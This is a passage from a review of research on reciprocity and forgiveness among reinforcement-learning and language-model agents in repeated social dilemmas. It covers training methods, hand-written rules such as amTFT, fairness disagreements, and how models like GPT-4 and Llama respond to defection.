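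Like the agents in the middle pool of the first table, the four partners in the prisoner's dilemma had each learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did. This is unsurprising given their rewards. Madhushani and colleagues used a simpler formula than McKee's, in which the tangent of an agent's angle gives its equivalent prosocial weight. The angles of 60° and 75° correspond to weights of about 1.7 and 3.7, far above the 2/3 at which agents in this 5/3/1/0 game start cooperating with any partner. The other two agents had weights of 0 and −0.27, so one was rewarded only for its own payoff and the other was also rewarded slightly for reducing its partner's.

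Madhushani and colleagues then tested the new agent with partners it had not met, including tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player that sometimes defected without cause, and grim players that tolerated one defection. It defected against them all. On a scale from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best, it scored 0.74, slightly below the 0.78 of an agent trained only against selfish partners. The agent did not learn to forgive a noisy reciprocator from its varied training pool, because none of the partners in the pool would have returned its cooperation.

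### Uncertain motives

Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences, randomly sets before each game whether the agents share rewards and how much each values the other's payoff. Each agent sees a noisy version of these values, and its noise level is also random and independent of its partner's. One agent may therefore know much more than its partner about how much they value each other's payoffs.

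Baker's prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b twice c, and a game lasts ten rounds on average. With two agents, half of the games involve no sharing. In the other half, each agent weights its own payoff and its partner's by random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent gains by cooperating, whatever the other does, if the weight on its partner's payoff is more than half the weight on its own, which happens three times in four. Across training, a partner therefore has an unconditional reason to cooperate in about three games out of eight. In the rest, it gains only if the agent returns its cooperation. An agent with very noisy information can tell which kind of game it is in only by watching what its partner does.

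After training, Baker removed the sharing and the noise and had the agents play the ordinary game. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with uncertain preferences cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against an always-defector than against an unconditional cooperator. The next table shows how the result depended on what agents knew during training.

| Information about shared rewards | What agents learned |
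|---|---|
| Separate noise levels and separate noisy readings | Cooperation with copies and clear reciprocity |
| The same noise level but separate noisy readings | Cooperation with copies, often also with an always-defector |
| The same noise level and the same noisy readings | Constant defection |

Noise alone was therefore not enough to produce reciprocity. Baker's explanation is that an agent with poor information learns to follow a partner who may know more, but has nothing to learn from the partner's moves when both see the same thing. In another comparison, agents that shared rewards almost equally and knew the exact values never became reciprocal. A 10% chance of meeting an earlier version of a policy also made reciprocity much more stable.

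Baker also trained groups of three agents that took turns playing and could watch each other's games. An agent that only watched until the last round then defected more often against a partner it had seen defect than against one it had seen cooperate. Agents were less reliable when they had to remember an old partner's good behaviour after that partner had played against a defector. In some runs they cooperated up to 60% more with the old partner than with the defector, but only if they had often met earlier versions of the policy in training.

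The agents had not trained with the always-defector or the unconditional cooperator, so their reciprocity extended to new partners. But neither partner tests forgiveness, which requires a partner that defects and then returns to cooperation. Baker counted defections over ten rounds, too few for rare slips to cause long feuds. Baker mentions tit-for-tat's trouble with errors as a safety risk but did not test whether the trained agents could recover from an error.

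### Choosing partners

Agents can also protect themselves by avoiding defectors, which gives others a reason to cooperate. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) simulated societies of Q-learners in which every agent chose a partner each round, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Agents saw only the last move each other agent had made, regardless of its opponent. The payoffs were T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0, equivalent to a donation game in which a cooperator gives its partner three times what it gives up.

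With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

- At first nearly all agents learned to defect, because they had not yet learned whom to choose.
- From about episode 2,500, they chose partners who had just cooperated and exploited them. Agents who cooperated also got more games, which gave cooperation a chance to pay.
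- From about episode 5,000, agents began defecting against known defectors, so exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome around episode 10,000, when 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
- After about episode 15,000, most agents played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

This version of tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, even if the partner made it against someone else. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that an agent that punishes a defector then looks like a defector itself, so others are less likely to choose it as a partner. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and often earned the most, but they depended on the tit-for-tat players to keep defectors in check.

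The same rule can pass a mistake around the population. Suppose A defects by accident and then meets B. B sees A's last move and defects, while A cooperates because B's record is clean. This clears A's record, but B's next partner will see B's defection and punish it. The punishment continues with a different pair each time until someone cooperates by accident or the agent with the bad record meets an unconditional cooperator and clears its record by cooperating.

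Anastassacos and colleagues did not trace individual mistakes in this way, but their agents kept exploring in 5% of moves, so mutual cooperation held up despite regular slips. More exploration led to less cooperation in the end, while too little kept agents from reaching the cooperative phase. All partners came from the same society, so the experiment didn't test how agents would treat outsiders.

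Punishers can keep their partners if other agents recognise when punishment is justified. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) combined partner selection with punishment and reports that agents came to prefer cooperators and "just punishers". They cooperated more than agents that had punishment alone, whose spells of cooperation gave way to free-riding. The distinction between just and unjust punishers resembles the standings in contrite tit-for-tat.

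Leaving a partner can replace retaliation altogether. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Each agent learns a single probability of cooperating, so leaving is its only way to punish a partner.

In a match of two rounds, cooperating instead of defecting costs an agent c per round, or 2c in all. Cooperating in the first round also lets the agent keep a partner who cooperated, and such partners are more cooperative than average. This raises the expected cooperation of its next partner by V, the variance of cooperation probabilities in the population. Agents therefore learn to cooperate more when

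bV > 2c.

If all agents have the same probability of cooperating, V is zero and an old partner is no better than a new one. Differences between agents are therefore essential, as they were in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations with unequal learning rates. Random learning updates can create these differences. In simulations that began with identical agents, a higher learning rate produced a group of cooperators.

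In short matches, the condition requires b to be more than eight times c, because the variance of probabilities can't exceed 1/4. (Russell and colleagues put the minimum at four times, but their formula gives eight.) Longer matches relax this requirement. In their simulations, b was 30 times c, and even then the populations split into cooperators and defectors. When agents always stayed with their partner or always switched, they learned to defect.

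Out-for-Tat prevents feuds, but it never forgives, so even an accidental defection ends a partnership. If two agents that otherwise always cooperated each defected by mistake in 5% of moves, their partnership would last about ten rounds on average. The loss of a partner would matter little in a population of cooperators, but more where many replacements are defectors. Russell and colleagues studied how cooperation rates change during learning. They did not study how pairs recover from an error, and they drew all partners from the population in training.

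### Half learners, half random strategies

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that selfish agents can learn to cooperate without shared rewards or a choice of partners. Their agents played matches of 100 rounds with payoffs of T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−1, which is the donation game with b=2 and c=1. Each learning agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

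The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had. They used recurrent neural networks, whose internal memory carries information from earlier rounds, so an agent could change its behaviour during a match while the network's weights stayed the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Most of the random partners would not reward cooperation. About one in eight reactive strategies would, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, though the random partners, unlike reactive strategies, also responded to their own last move. An agent that meets these partners therefore has to work out early in each match whether cooperation will be rewarded.

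Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, and agents using either one learned to cooperate with other learners. The first was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict moves and payoffs, simulates the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and makes the agent more likely to choose the move with the higher predicted payoff.

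Two changes to the training, each tested separately, led to mutual defection instead:

- **No fixed strategies.** The agents played only against another learner. They no longer met partners that called for different responses, so they had no reason to learn to adapt during a match.
- **Known partners.** The agents still met the same mixture, but at the start of each match they received either the fixed partner's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner. They could then respond correctly to each fixed strategy without studying its moves, and could learn a separate way of playing against learners.

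The pool was just as varied when the partners were known, so variety alone wasn't enough to produce cooperation. The agents also had to infer from their partner's moves what kind of partner they faced.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of effects, which they tested one at a time. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When they evaluated it against particular strategies, it identified each one during the match and moved towards the best response.

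They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which makes cooperation the partner's best option while the extorter keeps most of the gains. For example, suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner who always cooperates earns 0.2 a round while the extorter earns 1.4, and a partner who always defects earns nothing. An agent that adapts to its own payoff will therefore cooperate despite the unequal split. Its ability to adapt makes it vulnerable, since an extorter would gain nothing from an unconditional defector.

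Next, they trained two extorters against each other. Within a match, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. Weight updates reinforced this change, and the pair became more cooperative over training.

The reactive strategies described earlier help explain why two extorters can end up cooperating. If two players kept to the 60% rule, nearly all their rounds would end in mutual defection, because neither would ever restart cooperation. But each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, above the threshold of c/b = 0.5. Extorters must exceed this threshold to keep their partners cooperating, so two adaptive extorters give each other a reason to cooperate. This explanation is simplified, because Weis and colleagues' agents responded to the whole match so far.

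In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies keep agents adaptive, which makes it worthwhile for other learners to put pressure on them. Partway through training, agents using both methods tried to extort other learners at the start of a match, and cooperation rose as the match went on. They defected heavily once they had identified a fixed partner that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

The last step was less reliable with A2C. Two A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

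### Cooperation through pressure

The agents in the mixed pool cooperate because each can punish the other for defecting. Neither is rewarded for its partner's payoff. A developer interested only in its own agent's payoff could therefore still choose this training, which is an advantage over prosocial rewards. The training also avoids the weakness of agents that cooperate with anyone.

But the terms of cooperation depend on how much pressure each agent can put on the other. When Weis and colleagues trained an A2C agent against a frozen one, the A2C agent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. Under the game's payoffs, this means the frozen agent earned at most 0.5. A deployed agent with fixed weights could be in the same position if its partner is still learning. However, the frozen agent had trained only against fixed strategies, so the experiment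 doesn't show how well agents from the finished mixed pool would resist a new extorter.

Pressure also gives agents a reason to respond firmly to defection, which could make accidental defections harmful. An extorter that let defections pass would lose its hold on its partner. If A defects by accident, B may mistake this for attempted extortion and retaliate, and A may respond to B's retaliation in the same way. The random partners could have the opposite effect. Even a highly cooperative one defects now and then, so agents may learn that a single defection is weak evidence of how a partner will behave later. Weis and colleagues report how much the agents cooperated over training and within matches, but they did not make an agent defect in the middle of a cooperative match to see what followed.

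Their tests with particular fixed strategies don't settle the matter either, because those partners, like the random ones in training, responded only to the previous round. The agents adapted to them to raise their own payoffs. No test included a partner with a longer memory, such as one that retaliates twice before returning to cooperation or one that accepts punishment for its own mistakes.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. But Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy when they trained on their own rewards against copies of themselves, which fits the result without fixed strategies. The evidence for the mixed pool comes from small networks with 128 hidden units playing one game. Every match had exactly 100 rounds, and a known last round undermines cooperation. Weis and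 colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable model might notice when a match was about to finish.

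## Forgiveness built into reinforcement-learning agents

The training methods described so far let the learning process determine whether an agent forgives. A designer can instead write a forgiving rule by hand and use learning only for the parts the rule needs. Tit-for-tat is the obvious starting point, but in most games that learning agents play, no single action counts as defecting. In Coins, a common test game, two players move around a 5×5 grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A step to the left could be a move to take the other player's coin or a harmless detour.

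### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by judging each action by how much the partner gains from it. Their rule, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), has five steps:

1. Before the game, the designer trains two policies, or complete strategies, in self-play. Agents that learn from the sum of both players' rewards produce a cooperative policy, which in Coins collects only coins of the agent's own colour. Agents that learn from their own rewards produce a selfish policy, which grabs every coin.
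2. In the game itself, the agent begins with the cooperative policy. When its partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent estimates the partner's gain. This is the partner's expected total after the actual action minus its expected total after the cooperative one, assuming that both players cooperate from then on.
3. The agent adds this gain to a running debt.
4. Once the debt passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the debt multiplied by a penalty factor, which is greater than 1.
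5. The agent then clears the debt and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

The last step makes amTFT a form of limited retaliation, whereas tit-for-tat keeps retaliating until the partner cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that without noise, a partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided that the partner would lose enough if cooperation stopped, compared with the most it could gain from one deviation.

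In their Coins results, two cooperative agents earned 68 points each and two selfish agents earned 2 each. If a game lasts 500 steps, the average length in training, a player loses about 0.132 points for each step of mutual selfishness. Suppose the threshold is 2.5, the penalty factor is 1.5, and the partner steals three coins, gaining 1 point each time (ignoring any effect on later coins). The debt reaches 3 at the third theft, so the partner must lose more than 4.5 points during the punishment. That takes 35 steps, in which the partner loses 4.6 points and ends up 1.6 points worse off than if it had cooperated throughout. The agent loses 6 points from the thefts and another 4.6 while punishing.

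A partner that stops after two thefts keeps its 2 points. If it steals a third coin, it is punished for all three, so it can never have more than 2 points of unpunished gains at a time, whereas generous tit-for-tat sets no such limit.

### Noisy estimates and false alarms

The agent has to estimate its partner's gains, and errors in those estimates can add up to a debt that the partner doesn't owe. Suppose a cooperative partner often takes different routes from the ones the agent expects, and the agent makes 500 estimates of gains that are really zero, each with a random error of about 0.1 points. The debt then has roughly a one-in-four chance of crossing a threshold of 2.5 at some point. The chance is nearly two in three with a threshold of 1 and about one in forty with a threshold of 5. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lets a partner keep more stolen points.

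The penalty factor involves a similar trade-off. At a threshold of 2.5 and a factor of 1.5, a false alarm leads to about 29 steps of punishment, and each player loses 3.8 points if both play selfishly. Doubling the factor to 3 doubles that loss but also makes deliberate cheating less attractive.

A consistent error does more damage than a random one. If the agent overestimates its partner's gain by 0.01 points at every step, the debt reaches 2.5 points after 250 steps. For this reason, Lerer and Peysakhovich preferred to estimate gains with simulations rather than a trained network. The training data for a network trained only on cooperative play contains almost no stolen coins, so the network may badly misjudge the value of a theft. In the simulations, the agent runs many copies of the game from the current position, half starting with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative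 one, and compares the partner's average rewards. Extra training on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play made a network work in Coins, but it still did less well than simulation.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found that long simulations made the estimates so variable that their amTFT agents detected defections that hadn't happened. The researchers switched to comparing immediate rewards, which reduces the noise but can miss gains that arrive later.

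As with limited retaliation in revision games, a false alarm between two amTFT agents, A and B, can start a feud, because each may count the other's punishment as a new offence. The threshold makes this less likely, since A punishes again only if B gains more than that amount after A resumes cooperating.

### Results in Coins and Pong

The table shows average points per game in Coins. Grim here uses the same two policies as amTFT, but permanently switches to selfish play after any action its cooperative policy would not have taken.

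| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a selfish partner | Partner's points if it cooperates | Partner's points if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Two amTFT agents earned almost as much as two unconditional cooperators, so long runs of retaliation can't have been common. A partner earned twice as much by cooperating with amTFT as by playing selfishly against it. But a purely cooperative partner earned 3 points less with amTFT than with another cooperator, which suggests that amTFT sometimes punished it by mistake. Grim did far worse. Separately trained cooperators don't move in exactly the same way, and Grim treated these harmless differences as defections, so it ended up playing selfishly in nearly every game.

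Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested amTFT in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. Two cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth and averaged −1, two amTFT agents averaged −2, and two selfish agents averaged −7. It is less clear whether amTFT made cooperation worthwhile, because they report in their summary that a partner earned 2.5 points more by cooperating than by playing selfishly, but in their full table of results the partner earned −4 either way.

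In another experiment, a new selfish learner trained in Coins against a partner that did not learn. It learned to grab every coin when the partner was always cooperative or always selfish, but to cooperate when the partner was amTFT. This result could not be repeated in Pong, because the training method became unstable when the learner gave future rewards enough weight for the punishment to matter.

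As with other forms of limited retaliation, a selfish partner can exploit amTFT again after every punishment, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the penalty factor each time.

### Judging a partner by results

amTFT needs to see its partner's actions and predict their effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, developed a simpler rule that uses only the agent's own rewards. They tested it in Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so agents cooperate by leaving the young fish for their partner.

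The agent cooperates as long as its total reward so far is above

(1 − leniency) × reward with a cooperator + leniency × reward with a selfish partner,

and plays selfishly when it is below. With the Coins scores of 68 and −56 and a leniency of 5%, the threshold at the end of a game would be 61.8. To allow for bad luck, Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the average reward with a cooperator by a low value from simulated games, such as the 10th percentile. They also calculated a separate threshold for each point in the game.

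The agent starts cooperating again when its total reward rises back above the threshold. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". They proved that in a long enough game, an agent using the rule ends up cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The proof doesn't cover two agents that both use the rule. If bad luck pushed both below the threshold, they would play selfishly and keep earning too little to recover. This doesn't seem to have happened often in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, where pairs using the rule did well.

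The rule was compared with amTFT in Pong and in a riskier version of the game. In the standard version, a player loses 2 points whenever their partner scores. In the riskier version, the player instead has a 10% chance of losing 20 points, so the average loss is the same.

| Measure | Outcome rule, Pong | amTFT, Pong | Outcome rule, risky Pong | amTFT, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each agent in a matched pair | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
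| Score against a selfish partner, relative to two selfish players | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did at least as well as amTFT. In the risky version, a selfish partner could score several times before an agent using the simpler rule suffered a loss, so the partner gained by exploiting it. amTFT still made cooperation worthwhile because it judged each action by its expected effect. But pairs of amTFT agents did much worse than in ordinary Pong, probably because rare, large losses made the simulations noisier and caused more false alarms.

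An outcome-based rule also punishes bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by choosing one of two dice to roll, one that usually gives an equal split and one that usually doesn't. If the person chooses the first die and it gives an unequal split, the rule still counts them as a defector. They cite an experiment in which people, too, responded more to the result than to the choice of die.

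### Learning to match a partner's behaviour

Both of these rules switch between two fixed policies, which works less well when cooperation comes in degrees or involves more than two players. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had agents learn to reciprocate while they played. One agent, the innovator, learned from its own reward. The others, called imitators, also received a penalty equal to

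(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

A neural network estimated the niceness of an action from how much it raised or lowered the imitator's expected future reward. In Coins, the network gave stealing a coin an average score of −0.35 and every other action a score near zero. An agent's niceness is the sum of its past scores, weighted by a discount factor that makes older actions count for less and so sets how quickly the imitator forgives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a theft keeps 37% of its original weight after 100 steps, while with 0.9 it keeps 35% after ten.

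Imitators made selfish innovators more cooperative in Coins and in the five-player games Cleanup and Harvest, which had one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator regularly cleaned the river, and several imitators joined it. When several copies of a trained innovator continued learning without imitators, their cleaning and total reward quickly fell.

In Coins, the imitators did not match amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT's abrupt switches make the cost of defecting clearer to a learning partner. Their method suits larger games better because it needs no simulations and can match intermediate levels of cooperation. But it requires both agents to have the same actions and payoffs, since the imitator uses one network to evaluate them both.

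We can learn little about retaliation spirals from these experiments, because the innovator didn't reciprocate and the imitators matched only the innovator. Two imitators that matched each other might keep a conflict going. The penalty applies to being nicer than the other agent as well as less nice, so neither would have a reason to make the first generous move. They would have to wait for the memory of past harm to fade.

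### Cooperating slightly more than the partner

In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then mixed their action probabilities to produce any degree of cooperation from 0 (fully selfish) to 1 (fully cooperative). A neural network estimated the partner's degree of cooperation from recent play, and the agent responded with a slightly higher degree.

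Suppose two agents start at a cooperation level of 0, and each then sets its level 0.1 above its estimate of the other's. If the estimates are accurate, both move to 0.1, then 0.2, and reach full cooperation after ten updates. Against a partner that stays at 0, the agent never goes above 0.1. The computer program in Van Lange and colleagues' experiment similarly gave one coin more than its partner had given.

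Wang and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Apple-Pear, each agent prefers one kind of fruit and cooperates by leaving the other kind for its partner. In Fruit Gathering, agents can hit each other with a beam that temporarily removes the target from the game, and cooperative agents rarely do. Pairs using the method reached full cooperation in both games, even when both agents started out selfish.

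Each new estimate in Fruit Gathering had a weight of only 2%, so that a single misleading observation would not change the agent's behaviour too much. At that rate, the agent needs about 34 updates to move halfway towards a partner's new level of cooperation. When the partner switched between cooperation and defection, the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. But the agent tracked its partner less accurately when the switches came quickly, because the partner might change again before the agent had caught up.

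### Lenient learning

Lenient learning is also called forgiveness, but lenient agents forgive low payoffs during training rather than a partner's defections during play. Researchers developed it for teams whose members share a single reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these teams from agents with separate and partly conflicting rewards, such as players in the prisoner's dilemma.

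Suppose two robots each receive 10 points if they lift a box together, −10 if only one lifts, and 0 if neither does. Early in training, each lifts in only a quarter of attempts, so lifting earns an average of −5 and waiting earns −2.5. An ordinary learner therefore gives up on lifting, even though lifting together is best. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation, and Wei and Luke (2016) designed the algorithm in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* mainly to address it.

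A lenient learner accepts every update that raises an action's value but ignores some of those that would lower it. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) gives the standard formula for leniency,

1 − e^(−K × temperature),

where K is a constant and the temperature falls as training goes on. When K times the temperature is 2, the learner ignores about 86% of negative updates. When it has fallen to 0.2, the learner ignores only 18%. The robots therefore overlook most early failures and remember that lifting can earn 10, then gradually learn how reliable it is.

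*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied lenient learning to neural networks. In a task where agents carry an object together and receive partly random rewards, lenient agents were more likely to learn the best policy than agents using a related optimistic method. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists traffic-signal control as another use of lenient learning.

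Leniency, which means ignoring low payoffs, works when a partner's failures to cooperate are accidents of exploration that lower both agents' payoffs. It could make matters worse in the 5/3/1/0 prisoner's dilemma, because a lenient learner with no memory of past rounds would value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5, and so would defect. Leniency also fades during training, so it doesn't teach an agent to forgive a partner's mistakes afterwards.

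### When agents disagree about what is fair

All the hand-written rules above assume that both players have the same idea of cooperation. This is reasonable in Coins, where the players' positions are symmetrical, but in many situations two agents can cooperate in several ways, some better for one agent and some better for the other. Stastny and colleagues call the resulting conflict normative disagreement.

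In a modified version of Coins, some coins can be collected only when both players step on them at the same time, and others only by the player of the matching colour. The players earn the most in total by always taking the shared coins, but one of them gets more from these than the other. An agent that aims for equality therefore treats it as fair for the worse-off player to take some coins alone. An amTFT agent that aims for the highest total treats this as theft and punishes its partner.

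When two agents have different standards of cooperation, more forgiveness only delays retaliation. A higher punishment threshold can make false alarms rare when errors are random. But a partner that regularly takes coins its own standard allows adds to the debt each time, so the debt eventually passes any threshold in a long enough game. When the punishment ends, both agents return to their own standards and the debt starts growing again. Inferring the partner's intentions doesn't help either if the agent checks only whether a move was deliberate, because the partner took the coins deliberately.

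Stastny and colleagues' remedy gives the agent several acceptable standards of fairness. If its partner's behaviour fits a standard other than the one the agent is using, the agent picks again at random from its set instead of retaliating. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. The table shows how well pairs of agents cooperated, where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards.

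| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent aimed for the highest total and the second for equality, cooperation almost completely failed. Making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. When the standards were swapped, even inflexible agents scored 0.92, probably because the better-off agent would then let its partner take coins alone, while the partner didn't insist on taking any.

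A flexible agent is at a disadvantage with a partner that refuses to compromise, because it ends up following that partner's standard. Stastny and colleagues also use a simpler game in which two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A first player that accepts either outcome will get 2 with a partner that insists on Stravinsky, so its designer may prefer to make it insist on Bach. But if both designers make their agents insist on their own favourite, neither agent gets anything.

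They prove that no design avoids this trade-off completely. If both agents follow strategies that a partner can't exploit, but the strategies aim for different outcomes, each agent gets at most what it would from whichever outcome is worse for it. In the concert game, this limits the first player to 2 and the second to 1. Either agreement would give at least one of them more.

The remedy also depends on information that agents may not have. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew its partner's rewards and that the designer had listed the acceptable standards in advance. If an agent had to ask its partner what the partner valued, the partner would have a reason to lie.

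## Whether language-model agents forgive

Researchers usually get a language model to play a repeated game by putting the rules, payoffs and past moves in a prompt and asking for the next move. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of the models that Piche and colleagues trained on game rewards. Whether it forgives therefore depends on its earlier training and on the prompt. Most of the experiments below measured how often models cooperate, and only a few had a partner defect once and then cooperate again.

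### GPT-4 and a partner that defected once

The best-known finding is that GPT-4 did not forgive an opponent that defected only once. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order of the options, their labels, or the currency of the payoffs made no difference.

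This behaviour is consistent with both grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and exploitation. From round 2 on, the program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting every time earned GPT-4 the most points. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, as a player maximising its own score would. The fixed length of the game also favoured defection. A tit-for-tat partner that defected once by mistake would have been a better test, because GPT-4 would lose points by refusing to forgive it.

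Another version of the prompt, modelled on Fudenberg and colleagues' experiments with people, mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. This addition led GPT-4 to return to cooperation in round 3. It earned fewer points than it would have by defecting, because its partner would have cooperated anyway, so it was no longer simply exploiting that partner. Finding out whether GPT-4 was judging the defection or just being lenient would also require pairing it, under the same prompt, with a partner that keeps defecting.

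### More forgiving models

Other models from the same period forgave more. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Their forgiveness score rises when a model cooperates after a defection and falls when the model keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating.

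Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 rarely forgave. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any partner that ever defected, but in nearly all rounds with a partner that never defected.

Llama 3 was also playing the game better, since defecting always earns more against a random partner. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't forgive the way tit-for-tat players must, either. When Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with known strategies, these two most resembled always-cooperate with friendly partners and grim trigger with hostile ones. Tit-for-tat combines reluctance to defect first with readiness to retaliate and readiness to forgive, and none of the three models showed all three traits in the same setting.

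For one model, Llama 2, forgiveness depended on how much of the game's history the prompt included. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about five to ten rounds. If the prompt listed every past round, Llama 2 then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. If the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A ten-round experiment, like Akata and colleagues', would have been too short to show this difference.

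### A reasoning model that mistakes tit-for-tat for a defector

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they choose a move, so researchers can look for the point where cooperation goes wrong. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in this way. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs: always-cooperate, always-defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were 5/3/1/0. The prompt listed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of the game continuing after each round.

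Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence to ask which kind of partner it was facing and what it would do. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability it gave to the correct partner type fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

These games had no errors and tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model started every feud. Its partner copied the defection, and as mutual defections built up, the model increasingly took the partner for an always-defector. Mahadew and Shock's agents also became hostile by misjudging each other, but only after a few accidental defections.

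The short history made the mistake easier. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the prompt looks the same whether the partner is an always-defector, a grim player that the model has provoked, or a tit-for-tat player that would cooperate again as soon as the model did. The model could test for tit-for-tat by cooperating twice in a row. With a 70% chance of another round, this lowers its expected score by 1.7 points if the partner won't respond and raises it by 3.7 if the partner plays tit-for-tat. The test is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about one in three.

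Reasoning raised the probability that the model gave to the best move against four of its five partners. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning lowered that probability from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model finally misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same reasoning. In one game, it was almost certain that its partner was playing tit-for-tat until it reread one of its own old defections in the history, and it ruled tit-for-tat out a few sentences later.

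Tirapongprasert and colleagues also decoded which words the model's internal activations were making more likely. In round 17 of one tit-for-tat game, words related to exploitation appeared in the decoded activations 605 tokens (pieces of text) before the model first wrote "exploit". This suggests the suspicion influenced its reasoning before it showed up in the text, although a single example can't establish that it caused the defection. The study used one fairly small model, and larger ones may recognise tit-for-tat more reliably.

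### A betrayal followed by an apology

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether an agent would cooperate again after a betrayal. They used Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game with two firms, where higher total output lowers the price. If the firms produce x and y, the first earns x(15 − x − y). Selfish firms produce 5 each, and cooperating firms reduce this to 3.75 each.

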